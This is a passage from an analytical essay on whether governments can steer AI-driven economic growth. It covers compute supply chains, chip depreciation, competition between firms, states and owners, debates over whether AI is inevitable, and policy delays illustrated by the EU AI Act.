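Trammell answered by imagining a Mongolian economist some centuries ago who was told that machines would one day make everything except songs. The economist might have expected people to get all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The variety of machine-made products could keep growing in the same way. Trammell thinks this is more likely but accepts that the opposite could happen, and Imas says economists lack the data on consumer demand to settle the question.

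Thompson's view of human work and Trammell and Patel's view of inequality could both be right. Millions of people might do paid work that others value while their wages make up a small and shrinking share of total income. For labour to correct inequality as it used to, its share of spending would have to hold up as machine output grew.

### Who makes, owns and rents compute

A few firms control most stages of the supply of compute, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes.

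- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest patterns onto silicon.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the world's AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design.
- Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is the most expensive part of an AI chip.
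- Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Its chips provide over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use.
- Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that their share was 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

The firms that develop the best-known AI models often rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and get it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI, rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. A mill owner could rent a building or borrow money for looms, but rarely depended on a rival for most of his machinery.

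AI developers are less concentrated than their suppliers. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used compute equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. Most of the world's AI compute went to users other than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI notes that its other uses include recommendation systems, robotics and biology. It also notes that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. No developer can grow faster than the world's stock for long, so its growth will eventually depend on how many chips manufacturers can make.

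### The shortage of memory

Memory is already limiting chip production. Epoch AI describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. A senior Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry.

A single growing firm can buy more chips without raising their price. But when every AI developer spends more and memory makers cannot expand production immediately, part of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more chips. Compute then grows more slowly than spending, which weakens the loop from revenue to compute.

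AI firms have little room to take high-bandwidth memory from other buyers. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's supply by value in 2025. More of it has to come from new production lines, or from lines that now make other kinds of memory. The three manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and in 2025 demand for AI chips raised prices in those industries too. Because this memory is scarce, a government that wanted to influence the pace of AI could start with its supply.

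### How quickly chips lose their value

Trammell and Patel say the traditional rule of thumb is that capital loses 5 to 10 per cent of its value a year, and they cite an estimate of 30 per cent for the graphics chips that AI uses. A machine loses half its value in nine to ten years at a rate of 7 per cent, and in about two years at 30 per cent.

Old chips can lose almost all their resale value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running AI models with discarded hardware, tracked second-hand prices on eBay. By March 2026, Nvidia's V100, released in 2018, cost 60 dollars, 99.4 per cent less than its original price. The A100, released two years later, had lost 84 per cent. Fortune reports an analysis in which an H100 earns a profit of 36,000 dollars in its second year but makes a loss by its fourth.

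Most of this loss comes from competition with newer products and not from wear. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) expresses the idea in a formula for the yearly loss of value of firm i's AI capital:

δᵢ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ · max(0, Gapᵢ)

Here δ₀ is ordinary wear and maintenance, g is the speed at which the best AI improves, and Gap is how far the firm is behind the leader. The weights δ₁ and δ₂ set how much g and Gap matter. Suppose every firm's capital loses 5 per cent of its value a year to wear and 20 per cent to the general advance of AI. The leading firm then loses 25 per cent a year, and a firm far enough behind to lose another 20 per cent loses 45. A mill owner with old looms also suffered when a rival bought better ones, but the old looms often stayed useful for decades.

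Patel observes that an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist, because smarter models have made each hour of computing more valuable. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median advertised price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, and the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Only the oldest group became cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the sample of chips and providers changed over the period. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also found that rents for older chips rose during 2026.

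The resale and rental prices are compatible, since a loose card on eBay comes without the building, power and network that a rented chip includes. Old equipment can also stay profitable while a shortage lasts. At the end of November, Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, relayed a report that SpaceX had cut rents for its newest Nvidia chips by up to 35 per cent. If more owners cut rents, the estimate of a three-year economic life will look more plausible than it did in the summer.

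### Whether AI markets are harder to govern

Railways and electricity are better comparisons for compute than cotton mills, because they too needed enormous investment before they earned anything. In the United States, Congress placed the railways under a federal commission in 1887, and from 1907 states such as Wisconsin and New York began to regulate electricity companies through their own commissions. Regulators had an advantage over railway companies because track lasted for decades and could not be moved to another country, so its owners had to accept the rules or lose their investment.

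Both industries were also natural monopolies, at least locally, meaning that one firm could serve the whole market more cheaply than two. A competitor would have had to lay a second track between the same towns or put up a second set of wires. Governments could therefore let one company keep its market and control its prices in return.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly. Like a natural monopoly, AI has high upfront costs, since training a model is expensive and copying it is cheap. But every additional customer also needs compute. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training, so a large part of its costs grows with its sales. Leading models also go out of date quickly, and their developers have to pay for new ones. Several developers are similar in size, which supports the argument. It applies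 less well to the makers of chips and lithography machines, where a single firm dominates each market, whatever the reason.

If several AI developers continue to compete, the old bargain with utilities, which gave them a monopoly in exchange for regulation, suits AI badly. Competition may keep prices low without a regulator, but a government that wants to change the pace or direction of development has to deal with several firms at once. Trammell and Patel mention a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few large companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. That would create by law the concentration that made railways and power companies easier to control.

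AI markets are harder to govern than industrial ones, partly because models can be copied. A government can seize a railway, but it cannot recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to run. *Data Insights* puts the best such model six to seven months behind the leading closed models in its ability to attack or defend computer systems. Running these models still requires chips, which limits how much labour the copies can do.

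Private ownership is the other difficulty. Trammell and Patel report that firms without publicly traded shares held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Such firms publish less about themselves, and ordinary savers cannot buy into them. This has become less true of AI developers since the essay appeared. xAI, which Trammell and Patel used as an example of a company closed to ordinary savers, is now part of SpaceX, whose shares trade on the stock market, as do Anthropic's. Secrecy about compute has lasted longer, and it makes compute harder for regulators to measure than railway track was. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity over time in terms of electrical power, and Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million chips.

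A government that wants to limit AI can act on a small number of data centres, or on the few companies that make the chips, whereas inspectors who wanted to supervise the cotton industry had to visit thousands of mills. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. OpenAI's computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and even a site that draws a fraction of that is conspicuous. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

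Constant replacement of chips helps some kinds of steering and hinders others. If a country stops receiving new chips, its existing ones soon fall behind, so whoever controls the supply gets a new chance to influence AI every few years. But the same turnover makes capital harder to tax, because owners can escape a tax by building their next data centre elsewhere, without moving an existing one. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and all new investment goes to the other country, that country has twice as much capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year.

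Governments may find the pace of AI growth easier to influence than that of the cotton industry, as long as AI depends on scarce chips and very large sites. But the gains may be harder to share, because wages would no longer rise with the stock of capital and new investment can quickly move elsewhere. A tax on AI developers alone could also miss much of the gains. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail, rather than to the railway owners.

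These advantages also belong to only a few governments. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The Netherlands and Taiwan have authority over the companies that the rest of the supply chain depends on. Most other countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders but have little influence over how much of it firms build.

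## Competition between firms, states and owners

The governments with the most influence over chips and data centres compete with one another, and so do the firms they would have to regulate. Many people who doubt that anyone can steer AI-driven growth cite this competition as a reason. They argue that growth can continue when hardly anybody wants it to continue forever, because the firms, countries and owners of capital that reinvest more than others eventually control most of the economy, even if they start as a minority.

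### Firms

The classic version of this argument comes from Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867), which compares two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn and spends the money on clothes. This sequence, from a commodity to money to another commodity (C–M–C), ends when the farmer has the clothes. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. This sequence, from money to a commodity to more money (M–C–M′), has no natural end, because the merchant has as much reason to invest the £110 as the original £100. AI companies that put their revenue into more chips follow this second sequence.

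Marx writes that value takes on "an automatically active character" in this circuit. The German text has "automatic subject", which later writers have used for the idea that capital expands by itself while its owners merely carry out the process. But the circuit alone does not force anyone to reinvest. The merchant could spend the £110 on clothes, and in this part of the book Marx attributes the decision to keep investing to greed, calling the capitalist "a rational miser".

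The compulsion comes from competition. In a later chapter Marx argues that a capitalist has to "keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". Suppose two mills make cloth for 9 pence a yard and sell it for 10. One owner spends the profit on a country house, while the other buys looms that bring the cost down to 7 pence and cuts the price to 8½. At that price the first owner loses half a penny on every yard and has to buy the same looms or close, even without wanting a bigger business.

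Competition does not force owners to reinvest everything. Marx quotes a 1795 book on Manchester's manufacturers, which reports that early in the eighteenth century a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine set the neighbours talking, but that by the century's last decades manufacturers lived in some luxury. Marx adds that a certain amount of display even became good for business because it helped them get credit. The pressure to reinvest also weakens where a firm has no close rival. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, could probably invest less for a few years without losing customers to a competitor.

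AI developers are closer to the mill owners. Several are of similar size, and a developer that misses a round of training is soon selling an outdated model. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, point out that firms constantly retrain their models on the largest possible scale for commercial reasons, not because the technology requires it. Marx's distinction applies here too, since the technology would allow a developer to stop retraining, but the developer might not survive doing so.

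Competitive pressure is also a reason for governments to intervene. A mill owner who shortened the working day alone would have lost business to the others, but Britain's Factory Acts applied to competing mills alike. Similarly, a rule that limited every AI developer would put none of them at a disadvantage to the rest. But a law binds only the firms within its jurisdiction, and no authority has the power over countries that a government has over firms.

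### States

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 that military and economic competition can explain why technology sometimes seems to follow its own course, a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies that adopt more effective technologies and institutions become richer and stronger, and the rest have to copy them or lose out. Over time this narrows the range of arrangements that last, even if no government intended it.

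Dafoe thought that this still leaves some room for choice. Whether technology seems determined or chosen depends mainly on the scale at which one looks. Competition can remove most of the differences between countries over centuries, but laws, habits and political conflicts may decide a great deal in one country over ten years. A government that wants to slow or redirect AI is working on the smaller scale, where it has more freedom according to the theory.

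Faster growth shortens the period in which that freedom lasts. If two economies start at the same size and grow at the constant rates g₁ and g₂, compounded continuously, the ratio of their sizes after t years is

e^((g₁ − g₂)t)

If two economies start at the same size and grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year, the faster one is about 10 per cent larger after ten years, a gap its rival can tolerate. Now suppose that both are fully automated. One reinvests 60 per cent of its output and grows at 20 per cent a year, while the other reinvests 45 per cent and grows at 12.5 per cent. After ten years the faster economy is 2.1 times as large as the other, a gap that would take 75 years to develop at 3 and 2 per cent. After twenty years it is 4.5 times as large.

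People in the slower country live better at first because they consume 55 per cent of output, against 40 per cent in the faster country. But after a little over four years, the faster country's economy is so much larger that its people consume more. A government could still defend slower growth as a way to preserve jobs or reduce risks, but not for long as a way to let people consume more.

Binder (2026) concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that restraint would not last. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in the next state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both gave it up, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing it. Any country that broke the ban would be vastly richer within a few years,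 so the temptation to break it would remain for as long as the ban did.

Military power makes the argument much stronger. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. At 3 per cent growth, the same head start means only about 6 per cent more. Even moderate restraint would leave an economy far behind. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. After five years it would be about a quarter of the size of an economy that started equal but reinvested nearly everything and doubled every year.

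A country may therefore have an advantage if its government can hold down consumption. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, discusses this possibility in its podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* The episode covers why authoritarian regimes might do better in a race to build up industry, even if they had lost the race to develop the AI. It also covers the idea that an economy twice as large as its rival's could have the equivalent of a thirty-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That seems doubtful if the larger economy only has more factories, because economies have usually doubled over decades in which technology also improved, whereas Binder's economy doubles using existing methods.

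Binder's argument depends entirely on AI that can do all the work, and it assumes that almost any country could build an automated economy. At present, a country would need chips that nearly all come from one Taiwanese company, so the countries that control the supply could make it much harder for a newcomer to build one.

A firm that keeps losing money has to close, but a country with a shrinking share of world output keeps its territory unless somebody takes it. Conquest has become rare since 1945, and a small state with nuclear weapons can deter a much larger one. The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, mentions the Amish, who have refused much modern technology and still exist, though a stronger society might have conquered them in feudal times. But the Amish live inside a powerful country that protects them, and a whole nation that refused AI would need protection from somewhere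 else.

Governments may build an automated economy before they know whether a rival would attack. If each expects the other to build one, both will, even if neither had wanted to. An agreement that each side could verify would change those expectations. This makes restraint between states more feasible than Binder allows, as long as the number of countries able to build such an economy stays small.

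### Owners

Competition can favour growth inside a single country too, without bankruptcies or threats of war. Suppose that every owner of capital earns 10 per cent a year. Some owners reinvest 80 per cent of that income, so their wealth grows by 8 per cent a year. The others reinvest 40 per cent, so their wealth grows by 4 per cent. If the first group starts with a tenth of all capital, it will own half after 55 years. By then, owners as a whole will be reinvesting 60 per cent of their capital income, up from 44 per cent, even though nobody has changed their habits. That share will keep rising towards 80 per cent as the first group comes to own nearly all capital.

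In the past, death interrupted this process. Heirs often save less than the people who made the fortune, and the process then has to start again with someone else. It continues only if saving habits persist from one generation to the next, or if the owners do not die, as with foundations.

Very high returns would remove this obstacle. If capital earned 50 per cent a year and both groups kept the same habits, the keen savers would own half of it after 11 years, well within one lifetime. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, another podcast interview, Philip Trammell explains why, over the longer run, inheritance and family dynasties would matter far more after automation. People could no longer earn a new fortune by working, so wealth would depend much more on what they started with and how much of it they kept.

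In this example the other owners still grow richer, only more slowly, and can go on spending as they like, so "displaced" is too strong a word for them. They lose influence over investment, and perhaps over politics, if money buys political influence. A government could reverse this process more easily than it could stop an arms race, because the process depends on how fast fortunes grow after tax. A tax that took more from the fastest-growing fortunes would slow or end it, provided that the owners could not move their capital abroad.

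### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues, the three founders of Mechanize, argue partly from competition that technologies appear in a more or less fixed order, and that societies cannot give up one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. They consider AI such a technology, and expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. They conclude that full automation is inevitable, and add that people should hasten it because it is also desirable.

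Barnett and colleagues' evidence for a fixed order is that different people keep inventing the same things. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies without contact also came to resemble each other. The Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519 found street grids, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

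Drago answers with inventions that societies lost or did not use. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, and Roman concrete disappeared for almost two thousand years. In *Human agency at stake*, senyakk sides with Mechanize on this point and explains such gaps by missing preconditions. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used submarines in war for almost two centuries, because Drebbel's had no adequate propulsion and could not keep a crew alive for long. That explanation works less well for the wheel than for the submarine, since people can push a cart without draught animals.

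Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. They are much weaker evidence about what governments can do, because no government was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray. Lists of such inventions also leave out technologies that nobody developed.

Drago points to choices in the history of AI. Google published the research paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though it might have earned more by keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago believes decisions like these brought advanced AI forward by decades, though this is hard to establish. Even if they brought it forward by only five years, people had some control over the timing, which is enough for a government that wants to slow AI.

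Drago also objects that nobody could refute the claim about overwhelming advantages, because whenever a society does without a technology, Barnett and colleagues can reply that the technology's advantages were not overwhelming. The objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues name two things that one could check beforehand, whether the technology has a good substitute and how soon its benefits arrive, but they do not try to measure either for AI.

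The measured economic benefits of AI have been small so far, so a country that had gone without AI for the past three years would probably have lost little output. Computer security is an exception, and Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on one of Anthropic's models because of its ability to hack. But for the economy as a whole, governments are reacting mainly to what they expect AI to do.

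### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room to show the advantage of replacing workers. Someone has to be there to use a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, but if a robot can clean by itself, a manufacturer could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues expect the same to hold for almost every job.

Drago thinks that AI tools that assist people could remain competitive. People who want to keep their jobs far outnumber the companies that want to automate those jobs, so the makers of assistive tools would have more customers, learn faster from them and bring down their costs. Government subsidies kept solar and wind power going until they could compete with fossil fuels, and Drago wants public money and talented engineers to do the same for assistive AI.

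This part of the reply is weaker now than when Drago wrote it. AI agents were then still clumsy and assistive tools were clearly more useful, but agents now complete many research tasks without help. The comparison with solar power is also weak in one respect, as Drago partly acknowledges. Solar panels became competitive because people kept buying electricity, but people who have lost their wages cannot keep buying tools to help them work. Support for assistive AI would therefore have to come before many people lost their jobs. Drago co-founded a company that develops AI to serve individual users and so, like the founders of Mechanize, has a commercial interest in the answer.

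Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives, rather than the technology itself, determine how employers use AI. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time to listen to patients and explain things to them, or the managers of the practice could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. Societies can change these incentives, they argue, through taxes, antitrust law and wider duties for company boards.

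A medical practice that uses an AI assistant could keep five doctors and offer longer appointments, or keep only one doctor. But keeping five costs more, and patients or insurers may choose the cheaper practice. To protect the better outcome, a government would have to pay for longer appointments or require them of every practice. It could do this for doctors, who work where their patients live, but would find it harder to protect programmers, whose employers may compete with firms in countries that have no such rule.

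Schneier and Sanders's best example of another path is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data, using existing public computers and renewable hydropower. It proves that a public body can build a model for purposes other than profit, but not that such models would displace commercial ones, and its developers did not have to earn back what they spent. Schneier and Sanders doubt that countries could keep AI secret or keep a promise to scale it back, and they cite China's success with openly available models. In effect, they accept that competition between states prevents a slowdown, but not that it prevents governments from changing AI's direction or sharing the gains.

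*Human agency at stake*, by senyakk, makes a similar distinction from a more left-wing position. It accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that who owns the machines and who benefits from them are not. On this view, the fatalists have mistaken an unequal distribution of power for a law of history. The argument is consistent, but it needs more support than Mechanize's critics usually give, because if the countries that invest most come to dominate, redistribution can survive only where it does not reduce investment much.

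### Inevitability as ideology

Some critics on the left object to the claim that AI is inevitable. The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, argues that technology executives make this claim because they need money to build AI. In this view, investors who believe that AI is coming anyway pay for the data, chips and electricity that help to bring it about, so AI would be less certain to arrive without that belief.

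Caballero's model is similar in that overoptimistic investors can carry the economy to a high level of AI capital. The criticism that predictions of full automation are self-fulfilling does not prove that full automation won't happen. But it undermines the claim that physical constraints and incentives have already determined the outcome, since investors can change their minds.

The same blog post separates three statements that people often conflate: you cannot stop AI, you should not stop it, and you should build it as fast as you can. Barnett and colleagues make all three. The third is in tension with the first, because if hastening automation by ten years would do a great deal of good, delaying it by ten years could matter as much. Drago also asks why a company needs to recruit people for something that will happen regardless. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because a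 company can believe that automation is certain and still want to build it first.

The most useful reply is from keller, who shares much of Mechanize's determinism. Britain was bound to lose its colonies, keller argues, because a small country could not keep governing so much of the world. But Canada and Australia separated from it slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Even when an outcome is inevitable, most of what people care about can still be undecided. Keller also thinks that speeding up automation leaves societies less time to prepare, and that Mechanize should therefore argue that the benefits are worth it. Its essay has only a few sentences on cures for disease, longer lives and greater joy.

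### Technologies that societies did restrain

Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that societies largely gave up, nuclear power in the United States and human cloning. They argue that Americans could largely give up nuclear power because they had substitutes. Coal, oil, gas and dams could supply the same electricity at a similar price, so Americans lost little by building few new reactors. This explanation is convincing, since France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power and did not pull ahead of the United States economically as a result.

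Human cloning has no close substitute, and Barnett and colleagues call it an apparent counterexample. They answer that its benefits would come too slowly to put pressure on anyone. A cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, and only about one generation has passed since cloning people became feasible. That is probably part of the reason, but most people also find the idea repugnant, and no large industry stood to profit from it. By contrast, AI's benefits could arrive within months, most people don't find it repugnant, and some of the world's richest companies depend on it.

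Barnett and colleagues see the real test as nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which several countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. But the record is more mixed than they suggest. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and many others could have built them and did not. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Some countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, and most signed a treaty that allows inspectors to check what they do with nuclear material. Making the material for a bomb also requires specialised plants that are difficult to hide. Most countries have therefore gone without a weapon of overwhelming power for decades, although the leading powers have kept theirs.

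Most of the failed attempts at restraint concerned things that people could easily copy. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not contain Protestantism. Britain's ban on machinery exports and the American restrictions on encryption failed for the same reason. A published AI model resembles encryption software, since anyone can copy it. People who want to restrain AI therefore concentrate on the chips and data centres that run the model, which are harder to copy, like the plants that make nuclear material.

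The nuclear precedent is less encouraging for AI for two reasons. First, if some economies double every year or two, countries without such growth might fall further behind each year, which does not happen to countries without nuclear weapons. Second, the nuclear powers limited the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping their own, and a similar arrangement for AI might keep advanced systems out of most countries while growth continued in the United States and China.

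The economic cost of limiting AI also rises as AI improves. In most jobs people can still do the work about as well as AI or better, so a country that limited AI today would give up fairly little. In Binder's example of what might come later, a robot that cost 30,000 dollars and worked around the clock in place of labour at 30 dollars an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A government that banned such robots would have to resist nearly every employer in the country, and keep resisting while other countries used them.

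## Whether political correction can keep pace with growth

Competition makes countries reluctant to restrain AI. A world government with no rivals would not have this problem, but it might still fail to steer AI-driven growth because its decisions could take effect too late. Nick Land's 2017 essay on accelerationism is the best-known statement of this worry, although Land welcomes the outcome.

### Land's argument

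Land borrows the concept of feedback from cybernetics. Many early steam engines had a governor, a pair of heavy balls that spun with the engine. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, and when it slowed, they dropped and opened the valve again. This is negative feedback, because the response counteracts the change. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl.

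Land describes commerce and industry as a runaway circuit of positive feedback, in which each round speeds up the next. People still need time to notice what is happening, argue about it and agree on a response, and they assume they will always have it. Public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late", because growth is using up that time.

The 2017 essay uses the governor only as an example of negative feedback in general. Land gives that role to politics in an earlier blog post, *Re-accelerationism*. He describes progressive politics as a "decelerator" that drains momentum from industrial capitalism and uses it to expand. He adds that such mechanisms tend to overshoot and then correct too far the other way, which engineers call hunting.

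Land wants the brake on growth to fail. The blog post calls escape into runaway growth the "guiding objective", but someone who dreads that escape could accept all of Land's description. Tuomas (2022) separates the description from the goal in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a study of Land's philosophy. Tuomas thinks that Land has traced real tendencies of capitalism, including automation, but doubts that capital's break with humanity should be celebrated, and cites the climate crisis against Land's vision of the future.

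Land describes the political brake as working almost perfectly in the blog post but as having failed in the essay, and he measures neither the speed of growth nor the speed of politics. The blogger who republished the post, and who shares much of Land's outlook, thinks the brake is currently stronger than the acceleration. Land also defines capital as whatever keeps acceleration going, so a state that took charge of growth and sped it up would count as capital rather than as a counterexample. Without that definition, his argument is a claim about relative speeds, which one can at least try to check.

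### What a delay costs

Suppose a government notices a problem and its correction takes effect T years later. If the activity grows at a continuous rate g, it is larger by then by a factor of

e^(gT)

If a political correction takes four years, an activity that grows at 3 per cent a year will be 13 per cent larger when the correction arrives, and one that doubles every year will be 16 times as large. If the number of displaced workers doubled every year, a fund that could retrain all of them when parliament first debated it would cover only one in sixteen four years later. Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would be about 39 times as large after four years.

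A stronger correction does not always make up for the delay. Control theory gives an exact limit for a simple controller that tries to hold something at a target by pushing back in proportion to how far off it was T years ago. If deviations grow at rate g when left alone, the controller can hold the target only if gT is less than 1, however hard it pushes. If the push is too weak, the deviation keeps growing, and if it is too strong, it continues after the deviation has gone and produces the hunting that Land mentions. At 3 per cent growth the controller can respond up to 33 years late, but if deviations double every year it has to respond within 17 months. Governments are not simple controllers, and one that forecasts well can act on where things will be instead of where they were.

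Political correction requires a wide enough range of responses as well as speed. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) sets out the law of requisite variety, which says that to keep an outcome constant, a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment. A thermostat connected only to a heater can deal with a cold day but not a hot one. If a regulator faces twelve such disturbances and has three responses, at least four different outcomes remain possible. AI could make regulation harder by creating new kinds of business, fraud or weapon faster than agencies acquire powers to deal with them. But a government can reduce the number of cases it has to tell apart. An income tax, for instance, works much the same however people earned the income.

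David Collingridge described another difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Fast growth leaves governments less time between discovering a harm and finding the technology hard to change. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. *Radical Optionality* gives related advice for AI, which is to build the institutions early and leave open what they will do, because uncertainty otherwise tempts governments to wait.

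### How long the EU's AI Act has taken

The European Union's AI Act provides real figures for T. It bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the European Commission's proposal to 21 April 2021. The last two columns of the table show how much larger an activity would have grown since then at two different rates.

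| Step | Date | Years after proposal | At 3% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators agree on the text | 9 December 2023 | 2.6 | 8% larger | 6 times as large |
| Bans on certain uses apply | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 | 12% larger | 14 times |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4.3 | 14% larger | 19 times |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6.6 | 22% larger | 98 times |
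| Duties for high-risk AI in products apply | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7.3 | 24% larger | 155 times |

For stand-alone high-risk systems, most of the delay came after politicians had agreed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint those authorities. Nearly a year later, only a limited number had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

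The Act also ran into Collingridge's problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations. And the postponement may let some systems become entrenched. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

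Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, says in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system launched before the deadline might stay outside the law indefinitely. Selling one copy before the deadline is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. The exemption will probably matter less for products that developers keep improving, because a vendor who freezes the design to keep the exemption will soon be selling outdated software.

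The EU can move faster than the original timetable suggests. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the postponement became law in July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. The same regulation banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal. Amending an existing law is easier than writing a new one, and the fixed deadline made everyone focus on the task.

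Some of the delay may also reflect what the EU wanted. Its legislature passed the postponement in eight months, so procedure can't explain all of its slowness. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups, which found that 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations, though this doesn't prove that lobbying caused the postponement.

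### Emergency powers

In a crisis, governments can act within days. The United States Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 on the day it received the bill. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. Infections were then doubling roughly every three days, so each week of delay multiplied them by about five. By most accounts Britain locked down late, but the lockdown stopped the growth. This is the clearest case of a government stopping a process that grew far faster than any economy could.

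Growth in AI is less likely to provoke such a response. In 2020 the danger was visible in hospitals, nearly everyone wanted the infections to stop, and a stay-at-home order was simple to give. Many voters and investors want AI to grow, and its harms may be gradual or hard to trace. Emergency measures also work best for stopping something. When the US government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, it had to instruct only one company. To share out the gains from automation, it would have to decide who pays and who receives.

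In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on emergency declarations and executive orders, which are quick because they bypass the procedures that make governments accountable. They concede that unilateral action looks attractive because ordinary American policymaking is in poor shape, after decades in which more and more people gained the power to block decisions. They would rather spread the defence across society, for example by better protecting hospitals and power grids and paying people who report security flaws. Once the money and rules are in place, much of that work can continue without further central decisions. But Congress would have to provide the money, and so far it has done little.

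### Whether the effects of AI arrive as fast as AI improves

Which rate is used for g matters as much as the length of T. If the effects of AI depend on how it is used, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the relevant g is how fast organisations change, regardless of how fast AI methods improve.

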